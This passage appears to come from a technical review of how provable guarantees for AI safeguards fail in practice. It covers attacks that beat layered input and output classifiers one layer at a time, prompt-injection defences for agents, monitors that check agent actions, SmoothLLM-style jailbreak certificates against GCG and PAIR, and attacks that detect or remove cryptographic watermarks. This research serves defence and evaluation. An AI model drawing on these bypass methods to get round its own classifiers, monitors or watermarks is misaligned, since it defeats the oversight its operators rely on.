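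Testing an attack on the whole system can give a very different result. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets past the layers one at a time. The published paper, *STACK* (2026), reports that a system with input and output classifiers reduced the success rate of earlier attacks to 0% on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. The new attack succeeded 71% of the time, or 33% when the attacker had no access to the system. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* recommends hiding which layer blocked a request and testing layered systems with attacks designed to beat several layers.

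In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap for prompt injections against agents. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time against three combinations of defences, while attacks tailored to each combination succeeded 8% to 11% of the time. Tailored attacks had the same 8% success rate against a combination of four defences as against a combination of two. But the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks with the four defences, compared with 77.5% with the two and 80% with none.

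Chen and colleagues examined the 38 tasks that failed with the four defences and attributed 30 of the failures to interactions. In a related test, one defence marked untrusted text by adding characters to it, including a file's identifier, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. Preserving some of the information that the defences had removed raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%, and the fixed attacks still never succeeded. Each defence had worked as intended, so testing them separately wouldn't have revealed the problem.

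*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives some support to Ghanem's suggestion that a language model should be paired with conventional program analysis rather than a second model. Yang tested systems that check an agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions. The pair missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if the models failed independently. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when paired with one of the models, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

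Yang compares such pairs by calculating how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates and P is their joint miss rate, the number is ln P / ln g. When a request for human review counted as a miss, two language models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and a model paired with the rules was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using models from different companies made little difference.

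Adding more rules cut the rules' own miss rate by 20%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that had got past three language models. So improving one layer on its own may do nothing for the whole system.

Yang didn't establish that the rules and the models fail independently, because the statistical tests planned for this were inconclusive. The evaluation also included no attacker who adapted to the system, and an attacker who knows fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them. On another research team's set of risky commands, every layer missed more than half the cases, and the failures of each rule and model pair were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

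## Certificates from random noise, for images and for prompts

The perturbation aggregator that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested has one model answer altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote among the answers. This avoids the main problem with voting among different models, because the system chooses the alterations at random, so for any given prompt the copies fail independently by design, as secret coin flips made the networks of Shi and colleagues independent. The method comes from image classification, where its theorem needs almost no assumptions. The theorem for prompts looks similar but depends on a strong assumption about the attacks.

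### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how much an attacker can alter the image without changing that label.

Call the original classifier f and the image x. The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel value shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x a particular label, and suppose p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives that label to every image whose distance from x is less than

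R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the certified radius R is about 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that is compatible with p. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, but the old and new clouds overlap. Among all classifiers that give the label to 99% of the old cloud, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the share falls to

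Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, this is about 63% at d = 1 and falls to 50% at d ≈ 1.16. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumption about f.

Shi and colleagues had to assume that a typical network often resists an altered image, whereas Cohen and colleagues measure p for each image. A classifier that performs poorly on noisy images gets small radii or none. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the best noise level for each radius.

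| Radius | Images classified correctly and certified | Unaltered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

So the theorem holds for any classifier, but most of these images have no certificate at a radius of 1.

### Distance and sampling error

A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change ten pixels by 80 steps out of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8. The attacks that Shi and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 could change all 3,072 values of an image by 8, which is a distance of 1.74, so a certificate with radius 1.16 doesn't cover them. Cropping an image usually changes it by a much larger distance. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be extended beyond R without more information about f, because for any larger alteration, some classifier with the same p would change its label.

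The system can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates it. Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower confidence bound in place of p. The bound has up to a 0.1% chance of being too high, so the certificate for each image has a failure probability of up to that amount, which isn't negligible.

But this error would be easy to reduce. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, lowering the error from 0.1% to 2⁻⁴⁰ reduces the certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.45σ. The number of copies needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/error.

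The deployed system is also an approximation. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues suggest classifying as few as 100 copies in deployment, which takes 0.15 seconds, and abstaining when the vote is close. With 100 copies, the system abstained on 12% of ordinary images. The certificate rules out a wrong label within the certified radius, but an attacker can still make the system abstain much more often by moving an image almost to the edge of that radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

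### Rounding errors

The proof uses exact real numbers, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for certified radii that rounding had made slightly too large. Their attack finds the direction in which a classifier changes its label soonest, moves the image almost exactly as far as the certificate allows, and tries many values that differ only in the last digits.

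The first tests used linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact safe radius. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about half the time, probably because rounding makes a radius too large about as often as too small. That rate counts an attack as successful if its distance, as calculated by ordinary software, is within the radius. The rate was about 5% when the true distance had to be within the radius. On a small neural network for handwritten digits, a different certification method wrongly approved 15.8% of the altered images, again judged by calculated distance.

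Most of these violations have little practical importance. In one case, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the attack's distance was smaller by one in the last digit. However, the errors can become large in calculations with very large numbers.

Jin and colleagues also report successful attacks on randomized smoothing. The table gives the success rates for a digit classifier certified with 100 or 10,000 noisy copies.

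| Noise level σ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

These figures are weak evidence of a rounding problem. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce the attack and suspect sampling error. Jin and colleagues tried up to 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted a success if any of them lost a simple majority vote. When a vote is nearly tied, one of 1,000 attempts may well lose by chance. The table supports this explanation, because taking more copies reduces sampling error but shouldn't reduce rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge they didn't study how the two errors interact.

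Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem, which is that rounding may leave the two clouds of noisy copies with barely any overlap. The proof relies on this overlap, since measuring f on one cloud gives information about the other only where they overlap. For a suitably chosen pair of CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values differ by only two steps, they estimate a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ that a noisy copy of one could also have come from the other.

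A classifier can use traces of rounding to recognise which image a noisy copy came from. Voráček and Hein built a very simple classifier that got a certified radius of 1.26 around one point, even though a point only 0.82 away had a different label. Another got a certified radius of 3 on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images they used, although each had a misclassified neighbour within a distance of 1. A company could use such a classifier to cheat a certification agency, which they compare to the diesel scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. This requires a dishonest designer, because an outsider attacking an honestly trained network can't plant such a trick.

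The repair rounds every noisy pixel to a fixed grid, so the telltale digits never reach the classifier. It also draws the rounded values directly from a high-precision table of probabilities, using random integers instead of the usual approximate bell-curve generator. The only remaining assumption about the noise is that the system has a source of fair coin tosses.

For the simple classifier, the repaired method correctly certified a radius of 0.6. For ordinary networks, the repair made almost no difference. On one CIFAR-10 network, the share of images certified at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without. The time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds if the system reused the same noise for all images, and to 31.7 seconds if it drew new noise for each image. Reusing noise is valid for a fixed test set, but it makes the certificates' failures dependent on each other. The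 guarantee also wouldn't cover an attacker who learned the reused noise before choosing an image.

Jin and colleagues propose repairing the formula itself by having the program calculate a range that must contain the true radius and certify the lower end. The repair reduced their attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero, but they left its use with other certification methods to future work.

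### From images to prompts

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that a language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, with nothing in between them. Random masking can replace the noise. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, describe a masking method whose certificates cover attackers who replace a limited number of words in a film review or news article. Its designers claim no certificate against jailbreaks.

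The bigger obstacle is that the image theorem covers only inputs close to a benign original. An attacker who wants to jailbreak a chatbot usually writes the whole prompt, so there may be no original. A theorem about jailbreaks therefore has to restrict the attacker in some other way.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that the suffixes produced by GCG, the best-known attack of the time, are fragile. GCG adds a string of characters, often nonsense, to the end of a harmful request. It finds this suffix by a long automated search, which takes about 256,000 queries by default. GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2, but some ways of randomly altering 10% of the suffix's characters reduced these rates to below 1%.

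SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fraction q of the characters in each. It works without locating the adversarial suffix or detecting whether there is one. The model answers every copy, and a separate program classifies each answer as a jailbreak or not. The system then returns a random answer from the majority.

### The k-unstable premise

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds whenever fewer do. They describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption, which lets them calculate α, the probability that one altered copy doesn't jailbreak the model, from how often the random changes alter at least k of the suffix's characters.

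The rest of the argument is the arithmetic of coin tosses:

1. The system alters the copies independently, so each is harmless with probability α, whatever happens to the others.
2. The probability that exactly t of the N copies are harmless is C(N, t)αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N.
3. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies are harmless, because an even split counts in its favour. Its success probability is therefore the sum of these terms from t = N/2, rounded up, to t = N.

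With ten copies, the sum runs from five to ten. The table gives the results for three values of α.

| α | One copy | Ten copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 99.4% | above 99.99% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 83.4% | 98.3% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 36.7% | 2.7% |

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. When α is below one half, that outcome is a jailbreak, and adding copies eventually makes the system less safe than using a single altered copy. The loss at ten copies is small only because ties count as successes for the defence. If ties counted as breaches, the 36.7% would be 16.6%.

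In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) state a general condition for defences of this type. The failure probability is at most ε if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

Guaranteeing a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ this way takes 155 copies at α = 0.8 and 1,387 at α = 0.6. No number of copies is enough if α is below one half. So the failure probability is negligible in the number of copies, provided α stays above one half by a fixed margin. Each copy requires a full answer from the language model, and Robey and colleagues typically used no more than 20.

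Small errors in k have a large effect on α. Robey and colleagues illustrate their theorem with prompts of 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt means changing 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. By their formula, α is then about 0.78 if k = 8, 0.60 if k = 9 and 0.39 if k = 10. If the suffix survives nine changes instead of seven, the ten-copy guarantee falls from about 99% to 34%.

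Changing more characters would raise α, but it also makes ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and only 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. At higher rates, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judging programs count that reply as a jailbreak, although the theorem assumes the judge's verdicts are correct.

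In experiments, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. GCG needs to calculate how small changes affect the model's output, which SmoothLLM's random alterations prevent. Robey and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive attack, in which they ran GCG on a smoother imitation of the defence and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These did no better than suffixes from the ordinary attack. This suggests that GCG can't easily find suffixes that survive the alterations, but it doesn't test attacks that work without a suffix.

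### Measuring fragility instead of assuming it

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable premise on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. They generated attacks from 500 harmful prompts and counted how many still worked after different numbers of character changes. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, with no sharp cutoff at any k.

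A weaker premise, called (k, ε)-instability, replaces the original one. It assumes that once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. The probability that a single copy is harmless is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k changes hit the suffix. The binomial formula stays the same, and setting ε = 0 gives the original guarantee.

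To estimate ε, they fitted a curve of the form ae⁻ᵇⁱ + c to the success rate after i changes. They did this separately for each combination of model, attack and type of alteration. The attacks were GCG and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. For GCG on Llama-2, with characters replaced one by one, the fitted curve was

0.292e⁻⁰·³⁷⁶ⁱ + 0.013.

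This falls below 5% at i = 5.49, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the system changes 24 of the 240. At least six changes fall in the suffix about 98% of the time, which gives an α of at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee, but by their formula two copies would be enough, and ten would fail about twice in 100,000 attacks.

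That calculation uses a curve averaged over many attacks, but the definition applies to each suffix separately. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the alterations, in which case the formula is right. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty survives every alteration. The system would then fail on 5% of attacks, more than 2,000 times the calculated rate, however many copies it made. Hard inputs caused the same problem for votes among programs and among language models. Recording how often each suffix survives would show which case is closer to the truth.

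Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker can't see the random choices or adapt the suffix to the altered copies while the system is processing a request. The attacker could still send many requests and keep the suffixes that work, and these could have a much higher ε than the average in the experiment.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that anyone using the certificate should refit the curve for their own model and the attacks they expect. They also warn that their results may not apply to other attacks or larger models. Because the certificate depends so heavily on this fit, it is closer to a forecast about known attacks than to a guarantee against unknown ones.

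### Attacks with no fragile suffix

Many jailbreaks are ordinary, readable prompts that ask the model to play a character or that present a harmful request as fiction. These attacks work through their meaning, which survives a few misspellings. There may be no short string whose removal would disable them, in which case the whole prompt has to count as the suffix. If k, the number of changes needed to disable the attack, is larger than the total number the system makes, the formula gives α = 0 and the original theorem provides no guarantee.

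The newer premise can describe such an attack only if ε is large. If the attack survives 60% of alterations, α may be as low as 0.4, and voting then makes the defence less likely to succeed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's measurements show the beginning of this problem. As more characters changed, PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value.

Robey and colleagues had already found in 2023 that SmoothLLM almost eliminated successful GCG attacks but only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, it reduced PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29. The similar safeguard that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested helped only a little against a search over framing sentences.

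Lin and colleagues try to improve on SmoothLLM by repairing each altered copy before the model reads it, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it. They report better protection against GCG and PAIR. Their theorem replaces k with an assumption that α rises at some minimum rate as the system changes more of the prompt. But if an attack works because of its meaning, and the repair step preserves that meaning, the rate could be close to zero.

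Pratap and colleagues tested these assumptions with 100 readable jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Their six models had 14 to 35 billion parameters, at least twice as many as those Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested. Changing characters at random, as SmoothLLM does, increased the attacks' success rate. A possible reason, suggested by Lin and colleagues, is that models don't see such garbled text in training and may react to it unpredictably. The prompts weren't designed to beat these defences, so real attacks might be harder to stop.

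The study also included Erase-and-Check, a defence whose theorem makes no assumption about how the chatbot responds to altered text. It deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, up to a limit d, and runs a filter on every shortened version. If the attacker has added a suffix of at most d tokens, one of those versions is the bare harmful request, so the defence detects such attacks at least as reliably as the filter detects bare requests. The theorem does assume that the attack is a short suffix. In Pratap and colleagues' test, where the prompts had no such suffix, deleting more tokens didn't change the attacks' success rate.

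## Watermarks proved undetectable

Proofs that watermarks for AI-generated content are undetectable assume that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. This is a more traditional assumption than the one behind the certificates for prompts, which concerns how a language model responds to damaged text and which nobody can prove.

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets the owner of a model check later whether the model produced a given text or image. The signal should survive editing without making the content worse. These aims conflict, because a signal that survives editing needs a strong pattern, and a strong pattern can distort the content. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, address this with strings of bits, called codewords, that look random to anyone without a secret key. They prove three properties:

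- Robustness: the detector recognises a codeword even after a limited share of its bits have changed.
- Soundness: the detector doesn't flag a string that has nothing to do with the key.
- Undetectability: an efficient attacker without the secret key can't tell codewords from random strings, however many they see.

Each guarantee holds except with negligible probability. Undetectability protects quality, because if no efficient test can distinguish watermarked content from ordinary content, no efficient measure of quality can show a loss.

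### Hiding a codeword in random choices

A language model picks each word or piece of a word at random, according to probabilities it calculates. We can encode each choice as a series of bits. Suppose the model should write a 1 with probability p, where p is at most one half. The watermarked model reads the next bit of the codeword. If that bit is 0, it writes 0, and if the bit is 1, it writes 1 with probability 2p. A random bit is 1 half the time, so the model still writes a 1 with probability p overall.

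The written bit matches the codeword with probability ½ + p, which is 80% when p = 0.3 but only 51% when p = 0.01. Predictable text, where p is small, therefore carries almost no signal, so the theorem covers only text with enough entropy (randomness).

An image model usually starts from thousands of random numbers and gradually turns them into a picture. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) uses the codeword to set the signs of these numbers. The detector runs the model approximately backwards to recover the signs.

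### How the code works

The secret key is a list of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in a string and passes if an even number of those positions contain a 1. For example, the string 101100 passes a check on positions 1, 4 and 6 because two of those positions, 1 and 4, contain a 1. Flipping bit 4 would make this check fail, while flipping bit 2 would not affect it.

1. To generate the keys, the owner draws r random checks, each covering t of the n positions in a codeword. These are secret.
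2. The owner then draws g random strings that satisfy every check. These strings form the public key, along with a random n-bit mask.
3. To make a codeword, anyone with the public key adds up a random selection of the g strings, bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The sum still satisfies every check.
4. The encoder flips each bit with some fixed probability, then adds the mask.
5. To decode, the owner removes the mask and counts the failed checks. The decoder reports a watermark if fewer than (½ − r^(−1/4))r checks fail.

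Without the mask, a string of zeros would pass every check under every key, which would violate soundness.

If errors have changed 10% of a codeword's bits, a check on three positions still passes when none or two of the three have changed, which happens 75.6% of the time. A random string passes half the time. With 1,000 checks, the corrupted codeword fails about 244 and a random string about 500. The decoder's limit is 322 failures, so it rarely mistakes one for the other.

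Longer checks are harder for an attacker to find but tolerate fewer errors. The table shows both effects for codewords of 16,384 bits.

| Positions in each check (t) | Checks passed with 10% errors | Number of possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.6% | 2³⁹ |
| 7 | 60.5% | 2⁸⁶ |
| 14 | 52.2% | 2¹⁶⁰ |

Christ and Gunn let t grow in proportion to log n, the fastest rate at which the code can still tolerate a constant fraction of errors.

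### The two hardness assumptions

The proof of undetectability has two stages, each with its own premise. One relies on the planted XOR assumption, that an efficient attacker can't tell a collection of random strings from one whose strings all satisfy a single hidden check. The public key hides r checks, so Christ and Gunn add them one at a time. An attacker who recognises the whole key with advantage ε must recognise one of these additions with advantage at least ε/r. This loss of a factor r is the same kind as the loss of a factor q in the login example.

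The public strings then look random to the attacker, and the second stage relies on learning parity with noise (LPN). This is the assumption that a sum of random strings, with random errors added, is indistinguishable from a random string, even to someone who has all the strings. Without the errors, anyone could find which public strings went into a codeword by solving a set of linear equations.

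Cryptographers have studied LPN for much longer than planted XOR. Christ and Gunn also give a version that relies only on LPN being hard. They make g so small that the public key is almost perfectly random, but LPN then has to resist attackers with far more than polynomial time.

An early version of the paper made the planted XOR assumption for a number of strings proportional to n. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a known theorem disproved the assumption in that form. Christ and Gunn then reduced the number of strings, which avoided the problem without weakening their results.

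### The cost of breaking it

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, calculated how much computation three attacks on the text and image watermarks would take at usable sizes. All three start from the public key, which an attacker may have under the undetectability theorem.

The first attack recovers some of the secret checks by searching for each one in two halves, so the work grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible checks. The second attack looks for weak keys, which have an accidental regularity. Both attacks reveal whether content has a watermark.

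The third is meant to remove the watermark by identifying which bits of a codeword the encoder flipped, so that the attacker can change only the others. If 10% of the bits are already wrong and the attacker changes 20% of all bits at random, some changes undo existing errors and about 26% of the bits end up wrong. An attacker who avoids the existing errors reaches 30%, which may be more than the decoder can tolerate.

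The table gives the estimated number of operations for each attack. The nominal level is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible checks. Gunn and colleagues used that level as their security parameter, and Wang and colleagues also applied it to the text scheme because Christ and Gunn gave no concrete values.

| Scheme | t | Nominal level | Recovering checks | Weak keys | Finding the noise |
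|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, n = 2¹⁷ | 3 | 48 bits | 2²¹ | 2²³ | 2⁷² |
| Text, n = 2¹⁷ | 7 | 107 bits | 2⁵² | 2⁴³ | 2⁷⁴ |
| Text, n = 2¹⁷ | 14 | 202 bits | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁹⁴ | 2⁷³ |
| Images, n = 2¹⁴ | 3 | 39 bits | 2²² | 2²³ | 2⁵⁷ |
| Images, n = 2¹⁴ | 7 | 86 bits | 2⁴⁵ | 2⁵⁶ | 2⁴⁹ |

At the weakest settings, detecting the watermark takes about 2²² operations, a fraction of a second on a laptop. The image scheme never reaches 46 bits of security. For the text scheme, removing the watermark takes fewer than 2⁷⁵ operations at every setting with n up to 2¹⁷.

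The way the program builds the public strings creates weak keys. It draws the bits for the first 1% of positions at random, then sets each remaining position to the sum of t − 1 of those bits. With n = 2¹⁷ and t = 3, there are only about 859,000 possible sums for 130,000 positions, so thousands of pairs of positions should share the same sum. Before noise is added, the two bits in such a pair are equal in every codeword. If the encoder flips 10% of the bits, the two still agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% in a random string.

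Almost every text key is weak when t is 3 or 4, but only about one in 830,000 is weak when t is 7. The 2⁴³ operations in the table therefore include searching through about 830,000 keys to find a weak one. The attack threatens someone among a very large number of key holders, but not a provider whose single key is not weak.

### What happened on real models

Wang and colleagues tested the image scheme on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 128 keys and 16 images per key. At t = 3, the setting Gunn and colleagues mostly used, the first attack identified 93% of watermarked images and the second 96%, both without false alarms. When the attacker used other versions of Stable Diffusion to read the images, the first attack identified 61% or 95%, depending on the version.

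They also removed the watermark from 67 of 100 images by changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and from 96 when they allowed changes of up to 16 steps. This experiment seems to have started from codewords saved when the images were generated, so it didn't test the search that would take 2⁵⁷ operations.

An attacker may not need that search. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) describes an earlier attack that uses the signs of the image's starting numbers. Anyone who can run the model backwards can see these signs and push the image towards the opposite ones, without knowing any key. At t = 3 the encoder flips only 1.8% of the bits, so learning which bits it flips should add little to this simpler attack.

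Wang and colleagues tested the text watermark on 1,024-token responses from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 (higher temperatures make the model's choices more random), even the legitimate detector couldn't find the watermark. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60% of responses, but the text often switched between languages, and at 1.6 and above the text was nearly unreadable. Ordinary text from this model had too little entropy to meet the theorem's condition.

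### Why the theorem survives

None of these results contradicts Christ and Gunn's theorem, which concerns polynomial-time attackers as n grows. If t grows with log n, the number of possible checks grows like n^(log n). This growth is quasi-polynomial, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. A search through all the checks therefore falls outside the theorem, even if it is feasible at the sizes people use.

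The image scheme departs further from the theorem. Its decoder also recovers a message, using a method that works well only with short checks, so t stays fixed as n grows. The search then takes polynomial time, and the theorem doesn't apply at any size.

The weak keys come from a simplified key-generation method that Christ and Gunn use to explain their proof. In their formal definition, key generation draws the checks first and then chooses public strings at random from all those that satisfy them. Their robustness theorem covers only errors that don't depend on the key, whereas the third attack uses the public key to choose its errors.

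Larger codes would help, but Wang and colleagues calculate that 128-bit security requires n to exceed 2²⁴ for every choice of t. They assume that a language model outputs at most 2¹⁵ tokens and allow 32 bits per token, so n is at most 2²⁰, which is too small by a factor of at least 16. The DeepSeek model's vocabulary needs only 18 bits per token, so 2²⁴ bits would take more than 930,000 tokens. The largest image model they consider has 2¹⁶ starting numbers, which is too few by a factor of 256.

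Even 2²⁴ is probably too low. The estimate for the third attack assumes n³ operations for each guess about the noise, but the attacker only has to work out which of the g public strings went into the codeword. That takes roughly g³ operations per guess, and g is at most about 200 in the text settings above. The attack at n = 2¹⁷ would therefore take at most about 2⁴⁶ operations, not 2⁷⁴, or about five hours on a single 4 GHz processor at one operation per cycle. A successful attack would also reveal the watermark, since a random string is never so close to a sum of public strings.

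### Repairs

Wang and colleagues suggest raising n and t, although a higher t leaves less tolerance for editing. For images, they recommend adding more noise and dropping the decoding method that needs short checks.

They also propose a new way to generate keys, but the procedure as printed seems to create weak keys of its own. It starts from a matrix that includes an identity block, with a single 1 in each row, and keeps only g of the columns. At n = 2¹⁷, more than 1,000 positions would then be 0 in every public string, and the second attack works by finding identical positions. Taking random combinations of all the columns, as in Christ and Gunn's formal definition, would remove this weakness.

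The schemes' designers don't appear to have published a reply, but two of them had already acknowledged much of the problem. Christ, Golowich and colleagues write in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite, that motivated attackers can often learn the detection key at practical settings. For the image scheme with t = 3, an attacker can test about n³ possible checks against a collection of watermarked images. This attack doesn't require the public key, so keeping that key private wouldn't prevent it.

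### Newer codes and their premises

Christ and colleagues also propose a different code, which has no short checks to find. They take an ordinary error-correcting code, secretly shuffle the positions and relabel the symbols at each one, and add noise. They assume that the result looks random, which is called the permuted codes conjecture. The best attacks might then take close to exponential time. The watermark also tolerates insertions and deletions, even by an attacker who knows the secret key.

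The conjecture is new, and the evidence for it is limited. Christ and colleagues show that it follows from an earlier conjecture about permuted puzzles, and that a small sample of about log n codewords is almost perfectly random. But they show that omitting the shuffling, the relabelling or the noise can make the code insecure. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) calls the conjecture "less standard" and builds a public-key alternative. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (2026) examines the permuted code at actual response lengths of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

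The guaranteed tolerance for edits may also be tiny. If the text has α bits of entropy per token, the share of the text that can be edited without losing the guarantee scales roughly as α⁷, so halving the entropy divides that share by about 128.

Most of the team behind the cryptanalysis gave up undetectability instead. In *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep only the message inside an image watermark secret, such as a user's identity. A standard cipher with a 256-bit key encrypts the message, so its secrecy doesn't depend on the error-correcting code looking random. The encryption also uses a random 64-bit number for each image. After about five billion images, two would probably share a number, which could reveal how their messages differ.

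Some newer schemes also rely on assumptions about trained models. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that lets a provider issue detection keys that work only on certain topics. A conference could give each area chair a key for one subject. The proof requires a pseudorandom code, high-entropy outputs and a classifier that assigns the topics. It also assumes that small changes to an output have only a negligible probability of changing the topic the classifier assigns. Nobody has shown this for a real classifier, and the attacks on image classifiers described earlier suggest that it will often be false.

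Huang and colleagues also need a special kind of pseudorandom function. Cryptographers can build these from several hardness assumptions, including one about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A scheme that uses a lattice-based function depends on two hardness assumptions from different families, one about lattices and one about LPN or planted XOR.

### Attackers who can query the detector

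A hardness assumption doesn't help if the detector reveals the secret. Lee and Chang note that Google already lets the public check content for its SynthID watermark and that other companies plan similar services.

An earlier defence against removal multiplied an image's starting numbers by a secret matrix so that an attacker couldn't tell which direction led away from the watermark. Its designers proved that an attacker who sees only watermarked images can do no better than add random noise. Lee and Chang show that an attacker with access to the detector can recover the matrix. The owner uses the same matrix for every image, so the attacker needs to recover it only once.

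Their own scheme draws a new secret transformation for each image and uses a long-term one to hide it. They prove that no efficient attacker has a non-negligible advantage over someone who adds random noise √2 times as large as the attacker's change (about 41% larger). They also prove that this factor cannot be smaller. The guarantee is relative to random noise, so it gives little assurance for an image whose watermark random noise of that size would destroy.

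The attacker's queries are non-adaptive, as in Shi and colleagues' theorem. Lee and Chang argue that public detectors limit each account's query rate, and that an attacker can spread a fixed list over many accounts but has to send adaptive queries one after another. However, their definition also requires the attacker to finish querying before receiving the image to be cleaned. Huang and colleagues describe a simpler attacker, an author who keeps editing a text and rechecking it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The image theorem doesn't cover the equivalent attack on an image, which needs few queries and no mathematics.

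*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses "ideal" pseudorandom codes, which meet a stronger definition of security that lets the attacker adaptively query both the encoder and the decoder. The security proof for these codes assumes that a variant of LPN resists attackers with more than polynomial time. The guarantee still covers only errors in less than a quarter of the bits.

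### An impossibility result and its own premises

All these robustness theorems limit how much the attacker may change. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarking is impossible without such a limit, under assumptions they consider natural. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without seriously reducing the quality of the output.

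The main premise, as Christ and colleagues summarise it, is that the attacker can turn any response into a random response of the same quality. A random response of that quality usually can't carry the watermark, because the detector would flag a lot of ordinary text if it did. The attacker can therefore remove the watermark by replacing the response, without learning anything about the key. Zhang and colleagues used such an attack to remove several existing text and image watermarks with little loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

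The result doesn't contradict the robustness theorems, because this attacker may change every word. It also has no bearing on undetectability. Like the robustness theorems, the result is conditional. It assumes the attacker can produce a random response as good as the original, which an attacker with a weak model may be unable to do. This assumption is least plausible for tasks with few good answers, but those tasks also leave little randomness for embedding a watermark.

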